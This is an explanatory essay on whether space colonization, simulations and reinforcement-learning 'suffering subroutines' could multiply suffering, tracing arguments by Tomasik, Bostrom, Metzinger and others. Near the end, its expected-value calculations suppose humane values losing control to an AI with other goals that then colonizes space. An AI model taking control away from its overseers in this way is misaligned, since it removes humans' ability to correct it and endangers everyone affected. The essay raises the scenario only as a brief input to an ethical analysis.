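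None of those benefits requires animals. For terraforming to multiply wild-animal suffering, somebody has to reach the last and hardest stage, and the animals they introduce have to live roughly as animals do on Earth. Settlers who only wanted forests might still bring insects and worms, because soils and many flowering plants depend on them. Some enthusiasts also want as much life as possible. Marshall Savage's 1994 book *The Millennial Project* urged humanity to "carry the green fire-brand from star to star" and called refusing to do so a crime. Tomasik opened his essay with the passage to show how others see the matter, and added in a footnote that he would strongly dislike the project.

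Directed panspermia, the deliberate sending of microbes to other planets, could spread life without settlers. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1973 that life on Earth might have begun this way, with microbes sent by rocket from another civilization. At a thousandth of the speed of light, a rocket would cover 100,000 light years in 100 million years. Crick and Orgel imagined that the senders might have acted from "missionary zeal", but advised humans not to infect other planets before learning whether those planets already had life.

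Michael Mautner, a chemist, wanted humans to send life into space. He and Gregory Matloff, an expert on solar sails, worked out how to propel the probes. Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010) quotes Mautner as saying that "We have a moral obligation to plan for the propagation of life". The goal of his "panbiotic ethics" is to maximize the mass of living things multiplied by the time they exist, in kilogram-years. A tonne of bacteria scores the same as a tonne of mice over the same period, regardless of what the mice feel. Mautner adds that quality of life matters too and that people may wish to maximize conscious life in particular. Tomasik thinks a focus on conscious life makes the plan more dangerous, since only conscious life can suffer.

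Other supporters considered the ethics carefully but left out animals. In *Space ethics to test directed panspermia*, Makukov and shCherbak (2014) wanted to protect life against a disaster that destroyed the whole solar system. They saw two moral problems. The microbes might harm existing life, so Makukov and shCherbak proposed aiming at clouds where stars are still forming. They also proposed writing a message into the microbes' genetic code, because any intelligent beings that eventually evolved might otherwise never learn where they came from. Neither problem concerns the animals that could live before such beings evolved, though on Earth animals existed for hundreds of millions of years before anyone could have read such a message.

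For a probe to cause suffering, its microbes must survive the journey and take hold, animals must evolve from them, and those animals must be sentient and mostly die young. Suppose a million probes reach suitable planets, life takes hold on one in ten, and animals evolve on one in a hundred of those. That makes 1,000 planets, and if each had 10^19 insects, the upper estimate for Earth, there would be 10^22 at any one time. Nobody knows the real probabilities. Early death is the best-supported of these conditions, because natural selection would operate on any such planet. A later philosophical paper, *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues on this basis that suffering would predictably prevail there too. It adds that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that the senders of a probe could never fulfil those duties.

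The technology is also closer than anything else on Tomasik's list. Sandberg argues in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that humanity should wait, but expects small countries and rich individuals to be able to afford such missions soon. A worldwide majority against seeding would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

However, animals took about three billion years to appear on Earth. Tomasik thinks a civilization able to spread biological material would probably also send out machines that copy themselves. These machines could reach the seeded planets long before sentient life evolved there. Panspermia would therefore cause suffering on this scale mainly if Earth's civilization died out or stayed at home after launching the probes, or if its successors decided to leave the planets alone.

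Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion about terraforming, which he says "may be a moot point". He cites estimates that it would take at least thousands of years, and he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most. Digital minds don't need air or soil, so they would have no reason to make a planet habitable. This assumes that they, or people who prefer computers to forests, will decide how to use the planets. If biological humans stayed in control, they might want to terraform Mars. But a commenter on *Wild animal welfare in the far future* suggests they might find it easier to build O'Neill cylinders (huge rotating habitats in space). These would probably hold far fewer wild animals than a planet.

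### How little of a star's energy a planet uses

Tomasik's main reason for worrying more about computers is that planets catch so little sunlight. The Sun shines in every direction, and at Earth's distance *d* its light is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius. Its share of the light is therefore:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

With *R* at 6,371 km and *d* at 149.6 million km, this comes to 4.5 × 10^−10, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Plants and algae turn roughly a thousandth of that into food, so nearly all life on Earth depends on less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

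A civilization could collect all of the Sun's energy by surrounding it with solar panels and computers. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts and a human brain uses about 20, so even computers no more efficient than brains could run about 2 × 10^25 minds of human complexity.

Tomasik uses this to answer someone who hopes that colonization would mostly rescue suffering animals. He grants, though he considers both unlikely, that every planet within reach is full of suffering animals and that Earth's descendants are determined to help them. He still expects total suffering to rise, because the rescuers would also run so many computations. Computers powered by all of one star's light would contain as much suffering as the whole Earth, even if each unit of energy they used involved only one two-billionth as much suffering as a unit of sunlight falling on Earth does now.

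That is a very low threshold, but a civilization could stay below it. The available energy limits how much suffering is possible, but it is a poor guide to how much there will be. Using a star's energy to compute weather forecasts would create no suffering, and neither would any other computing if computers can't feel. Bostrom cited the same unused starlight as a reason to colonize space, assuming the resulting lives would be good. So the argument that colonization would multiply suffering depends on what people or machines would do with the energy, and whether they would have reasons to run minds that suffer.

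### Replaying the past

One possible reason is an interest in history. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that replaying the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He assumed 100 billion people living an average of 50 years, with 30 million seconds in a year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. These factors multiply to about ten times his total, but the difference hardly matters. A planet-sized computer, which he estimated could perform 10^42 operations per second, could replay human history about 67,000 times every second even at the top of the corrected range.

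The replayed people would suffer only if a computer can have experiences, which Bostrom assumes and Pearce doubts. The assumption is fairly modest because it covers only programs that copy the computational structure of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). A program that merely behaved like a person might still feel nothing. Many philosophers accept Bostrom's assumption, but no experiment has settled the question.

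Bostrom also expects simulators to save computing power by leaving out whatever the inhabitants wouldn't notice, such as the inside of the Earth. They might also leave out the minds of wild animals. A crude program could show a simulated human a moth fluttering against a lamp without simulating the moth's mind. A simulation of human history might therefore recreate the death camps but omit most suffering in nature.

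Tomasik thinks some people would want simulated animals to be realistic. In his 2014 essay, he imagines descendants who visit virtual wildernesses for pleasure and give the animals lifelike brains to make the experience more convincing. Games might let players kill monsters as sentient as today's wild animals. Some environmentalists might simulate nature for its own sake, even if nobody watched.

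But a realistic experience for the visitor doesn't obviously require anyone else to feel anything. Rick Searle made this point in Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013), using the example of someone who wants to experience the Battle of Gettysburg. The visitor may choose to feel pain, but why should the simulated soldier on the operating table feel the saw? A possible answer in Bostrom's paper is that it may be impossible to behave exactly like a human without being conscious, in which case a convincing soldier would have to feel it. Consciousness seems more likely to be necessary for a simulated soldier who can hold a conversation than for a simulated moth.

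Searle expected advanced civilizations to forbid such simulations. He compared them with animal experiments, which American research committees approve only if the work can yield new and important knowledge that no alternative would provide and the researchers treat the animals humanely. He thought a replay of history would yield new information but fail the other tests. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because these committees approve painful experiments on many animals every year and generally don't consider insects.

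A ban would also have to be enforced, and Bostrom points out that moral agreement isn't enough unless a civilization can stop the people who disagree. Searle replied that a society unable to stop rogue simulators would also be unable to control its weapons, and so would probably destroy itself. But lawmakers have more reason to control weapons, which threaten them directly, than simulations, which threaten only the people inside them. A government could easily control weapons strictly and neglect simulations, much as governments today guard nuclear material far more closely than they inspect farms.

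Bostrom considered another hopeful possibility, that posthumans might lose interest in simulating the past. It might have nothing left to teach them, and they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains directly.

### Simulated evolution, possible minds and war

Scientists might have better reasons than tourists to simulate minds that suffer. In Tomasik's later essay, a superintelligence simulates evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what kinds of aliens it might meet. If the simulated animals reproduce as real ones do, most will die soon after birth.

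Bostrom's figures suggest that this could take relatively little computing power. Suppose simulating an insect's brain takes a millionth of the computing that a human's does, or 10^11 operations per second. Simulating 10^19 insects, without their surroundings, would then take 10^30 operations per second. A planet-sized computer could run a trillion such populations at once, or simulate 400 million years of a single population in a little over three hours. In the first case, it would hold a billion times as many insects as the thousand seeded planets in the earlier example. In March 2013 Tomasik suggested that biological suffering might be tiny compared with digital suffering, and on these assumptions he would be right.

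Tomasik (2015) is too confident in calling it "just a matter of time" before researchers add enough AI to their models of natural selection for the simulated organisms to feel pain. Biologists leave detail out of their models on purpose, since a model as complicated as nature would be almost as hard to understand. Searle also argued that a civilization capable of simulating whole worlds would understand evolution well enough to work out the alternatives without simulating them. He may be right about general principles, but evolution depends on so many accidents that simulating it might be the only way to find out what a particular planet would produce.

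The same question arises for what Tomasik calls "organisms-that-might-have-been". Scientists exploring the range of possible minds might run enormous numbers of reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn from rewards and penalties. His 2011 example was a simulated mouse that learns to escape a cat, in a future version where the mouse is aware enough to feel terror. This would happen only if the scientists couldn't learn what they wanted by inspecting the program without running it, and if they either failed to notice the terror or decided that the results were worth it.

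Tomasik's other addition is that rival AIs might plan for war by simulating battles. They might use an improved version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that already controls the computer's side in the strategy game *Total War: Rome II*. A program using this method tries a possible move, plays the game forward to see the result, and repeats this many times, focusing on the moves that have gone well. The game represents soldiers with a few numbers, but Tomasik fears that accurate planning for a real war would require simulating them in such detail that they would suffer, and that they would die in every repetition of the battle.

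But a planner has a strong reason to avoid such detail. If simulating every soldier's mind takes a million times as much computation as treating a regiment as a single unit, a planner who does it can examine only a millionth as many possible battles. Competition would favour the crudest model that still predicts accurately. The scenario is more plausible for the enemy's leaders than for its infantry, because predicting how an intelligent opponent will respond may require something close to a copy of its mind. A singleton with no rivals left to fight would also have much less use for such simulations.

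### Cruelty and surprises

In all these cases, suffering is a side effect. In March 2013 Tomasik also mentioned sadists who might torture simulated people, and warned that war or a savage ideology could lead to simulated hells many times worse than the typical bad future. The current list of scenarios omits the sadists. Cruelty may well be rarer than indifference, as he had said in 2008, but it would tend to produce the most intense suffering, which matters most at his exchange rate.

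Tomasik thinks it plausible that most future suffering will come from something totally unexpected. For example, a discovery in physics might provide vastly more computing power or make it possible to create universes in a lab. Ignorance alone gives no reason to expect surprises to be bad, but he argues that most people who came upon a huge new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

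He also sees perhaps a 10 percent chance that, after enough reflection, he would decide that ordinary physical processes across much of the universe contain suffering. He expects that most people would agree to alter those processes if they could do so without giving up much else, which would probably reduce suffering.

### How well supported is each route?

| Route | Technology | Must computers be able to feel? | Likely motive |
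|---|---|---|---|
| Terraforming with animals | Early stages extend known engineering; animals are a distant prospect | No | Settlement, love of nature |
| Directed panspermia | Probes and hardy microbes are within reach; the evolution of animals is uncertain | No | Spreading life for its own sake |
| Replaying history | Far beyond present computers | Yes | Curiosity, entertainment |
| Simulating evolution or possible minds | Far beyond present computers | Yes | Science |
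| Rehearsing wars in detail | Far beyond present computers | Yes | Advantage over rivals |
| Deliberate torture | Depends on the number and complexity of the victims | Yes | Cruelty |

The two biological routes have the best evidence behind them, since many animals almost certainly suffer, though they are also the smallest in scale. The digital routes could be billions of times larger, but they all assume that computers can be conscious, which is unproven. Adding more digital routes to the list therefore raises the chance of suffering less than it seems to. If there is a 50 percent chance that no computer can feel, there is at least a 50 percent chance that none of these simulations will involve any suffering, however many reasons people have to run them.

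If computers can feel, a civilization that avoided three of the four digital routes could still cause enormous suffering through the fourth. It would still be uncertain whether a civilization had a motive to use any of these routes. The writers could only extrapolate from present-day humans, who like history and violent games and experiment on animals, but also pass laws against cruelty.

Tomasik often presented the worry in its smallest form, the spread of wildlife through terraforming and panspermia. In 2019 he explained that a main reason he mentioned these was that they sounded less speculative, though he expected them to be brief and followed by a much longer artificial future. The wildlife version reached readers outside his circle. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2016) quoted a passage from his own book asking whether colonizing the universe might be a catastrophe of cosmic proportions.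 In it, he credited the idea to two of Tomasik's essays, both about wild animals.

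## Could parts of a computer program suffer?

In 2009, Carl Shulman told Tomasik about a danger that Tomasik included in his 2011 list. An advanced AI might run huge numbers of small learning processes because they were useful, and these might suffer if they resembled the pain systems in animal brains closely enough. This could happen without anyone being cruel, since the AI's owners would keep the processes for profit or for an advantage over rivals. Shulman thought compassion could prevent it in a future without such competition.

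Tomasik called these processes "suffering subroutines". A subroutine is a part of a program that does one job for the rest, such as sorting a list. He explained the idea in *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), a conversation between himself and an invented sceptic called Alice. Unlike a sentient simulation, which deliberately models an animal or person, a subroutine need not model either, so its makers would have less reason to wonder whether it could feel.

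### How a simulated mouse learns to avoid a cat

The processes Shulman had in mind use reinforcement learning. The programmer scores what happens instead of telling the program what to do, and the program looks for behaviour that earns the highest total score. Each score is a number called a reward, which can be negative.

Suppose a simulated mouse starts in a hall with two doors. One leads to a passage where a cat is waiting, and the other to an empty pantry. If the cat catches the mouse, the reward is −1 and the run ends. Every other step has a reward of 0. The program keeps an estimate *V* of the total reward to expect from each place onwards, and every estimate starts at zero. After each step, it works out how far the result differed from its estimate:

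δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

*s* is the place the mouse has left, *s*′ is the place it has reached, and *r* is the reward for the step. The discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.9 in this example. The result, δ, is the prediction error. The program adds half of δ to its estimate for *s*.

| Run | Step | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall to passage | 0 | Hall: 0 |
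| 1 | Passage to cat | −1 | Passage: −0.5 |
| 2 | Hall to passage | 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 | Hall: −0.225 |
| 2 | Passage to cat | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | Passage: −0.75 |

On the first run, the error turns negative only when the cat strikes, but on the second it is already negative when the mouse enters the passage. If the program now compares the two doors, it gets −0.75 for the passage and 0 for the pantry, so the mouse goes to the pantry.

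Animal brains seem to do something similar. Bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely match δ, and once an animal has learned that a signal predicts food, the burst comes at the signal rather than the food. A standard definition describes pain as an unpleasant sensory experience that leads an animal to protect itself and to avoid the cause in future. The mouse meets part of this definition because it learns to avoid the cause, but whether it has any experience is disputed.

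The program also differs from an animal in important ways. Dopamine drives learning, but it isn't the same as pleasure, which comes mainly from eating the food rather than predicting it. Tomasik therefore suspects that any feeling would go with the reward *r* rather than the error δ. If so, a mouse that fully expected the cat would have nothing left to learn but would suffer just as much when caught. Brains may also have separate systems for seeking good things and avoiding bad ones, while the program uses a single number for both. The simulated mouse also lacks a body, a stress response and much else that goes on in the brain of an animal in pain.

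### Why Tomasik gave such programs a little weight

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argued that even existing programs of this kind matter slightly. He had three premises:

- Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many mental operations relevant to well-being a mind performs and how complex they are.
- Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of some important operations in animal brains.
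- Those operations affect how well things are going for the agent, which the ability to add numbers, for example, does not.

The first premise depends on his view of consciousness. He thinks everything is physical and that "conscious" is a label people apply to some physical processes, much as they apply "table" to some objects. He suggests that people recognise minds much as they see faces in clouds and toast, by picking up on certain signs. For minds, these include learning, flexible behaviour and speech. A process with only a few of these signs is a poor example of a mind, but he sees no sharp line below which a process is not a mind at all. He also uses evolution to argue against a sharp line. If consciousness had appeared suddenly, some completely unconscious parents must have had a fully conscious child, although their brains were almost the same.

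This makes a sudden jump to full consciousness unlikely, but it doesn't show that simple programs have any. Consciousness could come in degrees and still be completely absent from some things. Tomasik can answer that there is no natural point where consciousness falls to zero, because people decide how widely to apply the word "conscious". That answer will persuade only those who already share his view. Torrance, in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, defends the opposite position, that a being's capacity for conscious suffering is an objective fact about it.

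Tomasik replies that people who think consciousness is either present or absent should still give these programs some small probability of having it. The programs' expected importance would then be about the same as on the graded view, but the risks would differ. If a million programs each count for a millionth of a person on the graded view, together they certainly matter as much as one person. On the all-or-nothing view, there might be a one-in-a-million chance that they matter as much as a million people, and otherwise they don't matter at all. Tomasik accepts that the practical advice could also differ if scientists settled the question.

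He thought present programs matter very little. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, and he guessed that one learning update in a fly matters thousands of times more than one in a program. But a computer can make thousands of updates for each one a fly makes, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. He admitted that he had made up the number. Since the world has about 10^19 insects and far fewer graduate students, he thought insects deserved much more attention for now.

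Growth in computing could change that. Suppose a laptop performs 10^11 operations per second. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would do the work of 10^31 laptops. If it ran nothing but such programs, by Tomasik's guess they would matter as much as the insects of a trillion Earths. If his guess were a million times too high, they would still match the insects of a million Earths. The programs could therefore matter a great deal even if the guess is far too high, though not if their true weight is zero.

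In the meantime, he suggested treating the programs somewhat like laboratory animals. Researchers could use fewer of them, replace them with other methods, or train them with rewards instead of punishments. Video games were a good place to start, because players can see the characters. In one shooting game, the designers gave a computer-controlled fighter a reward of −1 for dying and −0.000002 for being wounded. But he expected most of the suffering to occur out of sight in industrial computing, which would make it hard to raise money for a group he imagined called "People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners".

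### Is a negative reward painful?

Tomasik himself raised a serious difficulty with calling negative rewards painful. Suppose the mouse lives for exactly 100 steps and goes back to the hall whenever the cat catches it. A mouse that avoids the cat scores 0, and one that gets caught three times scores −3. If the programmer adds 2 to every reward, the scores become 200 and 197. The better plan is still better by 3, so the mouse behaves as before, but none of its rewards is negative. It would be strange if this addition had turned a life of suffering into a happy one.

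Pearce's proposal to replace pain with gradients of well-being looks much like adding 2 to every reward. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist whose lecture notes Tomasik quotes, objected that a robot changed this way would still yell for help when injured, so its pain wouldn't seem to be gone. Pearce can reply that he wants to change what brains feel, not just the numbers used to describe it. But the mouse has only the numbers, and nobody knows what a corresponding change in feeling would be.

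The zero point does affect behaviour when the length of a life can vary. Suppose each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1, and being caught gives −1 and ends the run. A mouse that wanders for 50 steps scores −5, so it would do better to run straight to the cat. If the programmer adds 0.2 to every reward, wandering scores +5 and the mouse should stay away. One could therefore say that a life is bad when the agent would do better to end it, but Tomasik found this unconvincing because pain would still feel different from pleasure to someone who knew exactly when they would die.

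He preferred to say that bad experiences are those an agent tries to escape and have less of in future. But avoiding one thing is often the same as seeking another. A program that learns to balance a pole might be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

Tomasik never found a clear test for simple programs. In Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, a later introduction to the subject, he considers a program that finds the shortest route between two points. It nearly always succeeds, which might make it happy, but it spends nearly all of its running time still searching, which might make it unhappy. Shulman commented on the dialogue that there could be "smiling happy subroutines too", so the idea gives no general reason to expect a worse future. The examples support him, since they give a reason to worry about large numbers of subroutines only to someone who, like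 Tomasik, gives suffering extra weight.

### How many subjects are there, and where do they stop?

Much of the argument depends on how many beings might suffer, so it matters whether anyone can count them. Programmers often divide a program into subroutines for convenience, and the compiler may merge them again when it prepares the program to run. The computer does the same work either way, so it would be odd if the number of possible sufferers changed.

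Counting their frustrations is no easier. Suppose 20 processes write to the same part of a disk in turn, each erasing what the last one wrote. If each process "wants" its own data to stay there, 19 fail, but if each "wants" only the disk to hold some data, all 20 succeed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk dialogue, Alice points out that a large mind might contain smaller ones, which contain smaller ones still, and asks how anyone could count them. Tomasik agrees that the question needs an answer but leaves it largely to "our more intelligent descendants".

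He later proposed adding up every way of describing a process, with each description weighted by how well it fits:

value of a process = sum of (value of each description × how well it fits)

If seriously frustrating someone's goals has a value of −100, and killing a video-game enemy fits that description to a degree of one millionth, then killing one enemy has a value of −0.0001 and killing a billion has a value of −100,000. The formula doesn't require choosing one correct description, but it includes no method for judging the fit, which Tomasik admits is subjective.

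Another difficulty is that the view could apply to almost everything. The dialogue draws on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a brain broadcasts it widely among its parts. But stock exchanges also broadcast prices, newspapers broadcast stories, and the pancreas broadcasts insulin through the blood. Tomasik took seriously the possibility that some of these systems are slightly conscious. One could even say that two electrons that repel each other prefer to be further apart. The Sun has roughly 10^57 electrons, so if each mattered only 10^−30 as much as an insect, the Sun would still matter a hundred million times more than all the insects on Earth.

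Many people would take this as proof that the reasoning has gone wrong. Tomasik replied that programs have a better claim to moral concern than electrons because many programs compare options and choose the best, although he noted that physicists can also describe the motion of particles as a kind of optimization. He said he felt little sympathy for simple software. He felt more for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, when he considered it as a whole, and more still for insects. Weighting systems by sympathy keeps physical processes from outweighing everything else, but the weights then depend on what a person happens to feel. When Alice asks why she shouldn't care only about humans and perhaps some animals, he tells her that she can.

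Alice's best objection is that pain may have been useful to competing animals, but all the parts of a single AI would serve the same goal, and a good designer would replace trial and error with direct calculation wherever possible. Tomasik answers that competition between parts can be an efficient way to solve problems, and that an AI might set up rival research teams and give more computing power to the ones that do best. He doubts that calculation could replace every such process. Both are speculating about machines nobody has built, but Alice's objection is a reason to expect fewer of these processes, whatever one thinks about consciousness.

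### Thomas Metzinger's separate warning

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, had reached a similar worry through a different argument, which *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) traces to his 2003 book *Being No One*. The argument is that anyone who builds a machine able to have unpleasant experiences has given it the main ingredient of suffering, and that the machine may suffer whenever it can't act to end them. Yet in the same book he calls a working model of full human-like consciousness "the ultimate technological utopian dream", in a passage that Gamez quotes in *Machine Consciousness*.

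In *The Ego Tunnel* (2009), Metzinger imagined scientists asking an ethics committee for money to breed babies with mental disabilities for research. The committee would be horrified. He argued that the first conscious machines would probably be in a similar position to those babies, with poor senses, clumsy movements and faults their makers hadn't foreseen. In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (2013), he repeated the example and proposed that nobody should create artificial suffering, or even risk it, without good reasons. He based this on the principle of minimizing the total suffering in the universe, which he called "moderate negative utilitarianism".

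Metzinger's early concern was mainly faulty prototypes in laboratories, while Shulman and Tomasik worried about efficient processes that worked as intended and ran in vast numbers. Metzinger also had much stricter criteria for suffering. *What If They Need To Suffer?* (Metzinger, 2015) listed four necessary conditions, and Tomasik answered each in an addition to his dialogue.

| Metzinger's condition | Does the simulated mouse meet it? | Tomasik's reply |
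|---|---|---|
| It is conscious | Nobody has shown that it is | Every system is at least slightly conscious |
| It has a conscious model of itself, so the suffering feels like its own | No | A depressed person may feel that the whole world is bad without thinking of the badness as their own |
| The state is negative | Only if a negative number is enough | Information that produces avoidance may be enough |
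| The state seems undeniably real | Not unless it is conscious | A person can be in pain and unsure of it, and simple agents can't doubt anything |

On Metzinger's account, the mouse can't suffer, because it has no conscious model of itself. Tomasik's example of depression is less decisive than he suggests. A person who feels that everything is bad may still experience the feeling as their own without putting that into words. Metzinger's condition concerns this sense of ownership rather than the thought "I am suffering".

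The two lines of thought seem to have begun independently. Tomasik credited Shulman with the idea, and Tomasik's 2014 survey of earlier work on the welfare of machines doesn't mention Metzinger. The first clear sign of contact is Tomasik's reply to the 2015 essay, which he added by April 2017. Contact in the other direction came later, when Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) cited Horta on suffering in nature and thanked Vinding for a comment. By then Metzinger was also writing about scale and profit, warning of a "suffering explosion" and arguing that companies would find artificial suffering attractive if it made their systems learn faster. He called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aimed at artificial consciousness or knowingly risked it. In a 2022 interview with the Sentience Institute, he said that at least four research groups had more or less told him they would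 build a conscious machine if they could. He also expected scientists to eventually treat consciousness as a matter of degree, which is closer to Tomasik's view.

### Later work on suffering in AI

Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, asked whether engineers could keep the benefits of consciousness without the suffering. They cited simulations in which agents driven by a mixture of good and bad feelings did better than those driven by good feelings alone. This is some evidence against Pearce's gradients of well-being and for Shulman's fear that suffering might be useful, though the "feelings" in a simulation are again only numbers. They proposed building machines that don't identify with their models of themselves, partly by training them in something like Buddhist meditation. Bad states would still occur and guide behaviour, but there would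 be no self to suffer from them. They offered this as a hypothesis, and nobody could test it without a way to tell whether a machine was suffering.

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of the field, cites Metzinger's warning alongside a 2017 paper by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor on the danger of mass-producing artificial minds that suffer. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) disputes Metzinger's comparison of conscious machines to human beings, stressing that machines are artefacts people make for practical purposes.

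Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, reported that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted yet. He endorsed Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's argument that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is well above one in a thousand, which they consider high enough to require precautions. He also cited Adrià Moret's argument that advanced AI systems will plausibly have interests of their own on all three main theories of well-being. Both arguments are stronger for sophisticated systems than for the small processes inside them. A system could be conscious even if none of its subroutines were, just as a person can be conscious without conscious neurons.

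Metzinger now thinks the most immediate danger is that people will believe machines are conscious when they aren't. He suggests forbidding chatbots to call themselves "I". Tomasik had warned in 2014 that people can feel too much sympathy or too little, because they grow fond of dolls but feel nothing for a calculation on a distant computer. A ban on the word "I" might keep people from sympathizing too much with chatbots, but it wouldn't help them sympathize with a subroutine, which has no way to say "I".

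## Would space colonization increase or reduce total suffering?

A civilization that could fill space with wildlife, simulations and suffering subroutines might also relieve suffering that already exists there. Tomasik thought it would probably add more suffering than it removed. He put the probability of this at about 75 percent on 24 March 2013 and at about 70 percent in the current version of his essay. His estimate was also about 70 percent in an essay he had posted by 19 March 2013, and it is 72 percent in a table of his beliefs on Reducing Suffering, from 2015 or later. These small differences probably mean little. He listed considerations on each side but never calculated a total, and he described most of the numbers in the table as quick intuitive guesses.

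### What the estimate leaves out

The estimates leave out happiness, so colonizing an empty region would count as increasing suffering even if the colony contained a trillion units of happiness and one unit of suffering. That makes 70 percent surprisingly low, since almost any colony would contain some suffering. The other 30 percent has to come from futures where colonists prevent more suffering than their civilization creates.

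Pablo Stafforini, who answered the same question, thought it 99 percent likely that colonization would increase suffering, but gave only a 1 percent chance that suffering would exceed happiness. He had first understood the question in the second sense because Tomasik's wording, which Tomasik later changed, asked whether colonization would "cause net suffering". Stafforini later disowned both figures. Tomasik put the chance that suffering would exceed happiness at slightly under 50 percent.

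Expected suffering also depends on how much suffering each outcome would cause or prevent, not just on its probability. In one of his 2013 examples, Tomasik scored bad colonization as −1 and good colonization as +1, so a 70 percent chance of bad colonization and a 30 percent chance of good came to −0.4. If the good outcomes prevented three times as much suffering as the bad ones caused, the total would be 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, although colonization would still be 70 percent likely to make things worse. Tomasik instead expected the bad outcomes to be more extreme, because he thought the worst futures could be orders of magnitude worse than a typical bad one. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* compares a colonized universe to Omelas, a fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and argues that nobody could make the terrible outcomes unlikely enough.

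### Rescue, trade and discovery

Colonists could reduce suffering by rescuing animals on other planets, as Pearce hoped, but they could also spread Earth's animals, which Tomasik thought more likely. Nobody has found life elsewhere, and if it exists, most of it may resemble bacteria or plants, while Earth's animals exist and can almost certainly suffer. More planets could probably support life than already have it. A capsule of microbes is also much easier to send than a probe that can look after an ecosystem. Environmentalists might want alien habitats left alone, and other people might refuse to pay for a rescue unless they already planned to mine the planet.

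Suppose a galaxy has 1,000 planets with suffering animals and 100,000 that could support such animals but have none. If every inhabited planet contains the same amount of suffering, colonists who rescued the animals on all 1,000 would still increase total suffering if similar animals then spread to more than 1,000 of the others. However, colonists who cared enough to rescue alien animals would probably avoid creating new ones on a large scale. Tomasik's argument about unused starlight avoids this difficulty because it concerns the rescuers' computers rather than any animals they spread.

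Colonists might also persuade alien civilizations to treat their simulated minds better. Tomasik thought such bargains should often be possible. A civilization that already controls millions of stars gains little from one more, so each side can give up something it hardly values for something it cares about. Humans might give aliens a few stars in return for making their experiments less painful. On the other hand, post-humans would run simulations of their own, and these would more often contain suffering that humans recognise, because people tend to simulate minds like theirs. In 2013 he added that humans don't know whether there is anyone to bargain with, but can be fairly sure that their descendants would run simulations.

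A bargain with the aliens would have to remove a lot of suffering to offset what the colonists add. If the aliens' civilization contains 100 units of suffering and the colonists' contains 50, the colonists have to persuade the aliens to remove more than half of theirs for colonization to reduce the total.

Unexpected discoveries might also reduce suffering, but most new powers could increase it just as easily. A technique for reducing the number of living things in the universe could probably be used to raise that number too, and Tomasik thought more people would want to raise it. The main exception he offered was relieving suffering in ordinary physical processes, which depends on a view of suffering that few people hold.

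### If aliens would come anyway

The comparison so far assumes that a region stays empty if humans don't colonize it. If aliens would eventually take the region, staying home might only leave it to a crueller civilization. In a simple calculation, Tomasik scored colonization by a random alien civilization as −1, colonization under humane human values as −0.5, and no colonization as 0. Let *P* be the probability that aliens come if humans don't. If human colonization were certain to follow humane values, it would be better than staying home whenever −0.5 > −*P*, or *P* > 0.5.

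But humane values might lose control, either to an AI with other goals or to competition that rewards ruthlessness. Let *Q* be the probability of that, and score the result as −1, the same as for aliens:

Earth colonizes: −1 × *Q* − 0.5 × (1 − *Q*) = −0.5 − 0.5*Q*

Earth stays home: −*P*

Colonizing is better when −0.5 − 0.5*Q* > −*P*, which means:

*P* > 0.5 + 0.5*Q*

If *Q* is 0.5, Earth's colonization scores −0.75, so the chance of aliens coming instead must exceed 0.75. Tomasik suspected that 0.5 was too low because the dominant powers on Earth have changed so often. If *Q* is 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.9.

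He then allowed for the possibility that a rogue AI would cause a different amount of suffering from an ordinary alien civilization. Let *H* be the value of colonization by such an AI, and suppose aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With *Q* at 0.5:

Earth colonizes: 0.5*H* − 0.25

Earth stays home: *P* × (0.5*H* − 0.5)

Doubling both sides shows that colonizing is better when *H* − 0.5 > *P*(*H* − 1). Since *H* − 1 is negative for any *H* below 1, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

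*P* > (*H* − 0.5) / (*H* − 1)

| Value of rogue-AI colonization (*H*) | Earth colonizes | Aliens colonize | Earth's colonization is better if *P* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| −10 | −5.25 | −5.5 | about 0.955 |

Humans do better than aliens by 0.25 in every row. That difference is half of the harm aliens would cause when a rogue AI does no harm, but less than a twentieth of it when *H* is −10. Someone who thinks rogue AI would be terrible therefore has less reason to want humans to arrive first, because both civilizations run the same risk of creating one.

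### How likely are the aliens?

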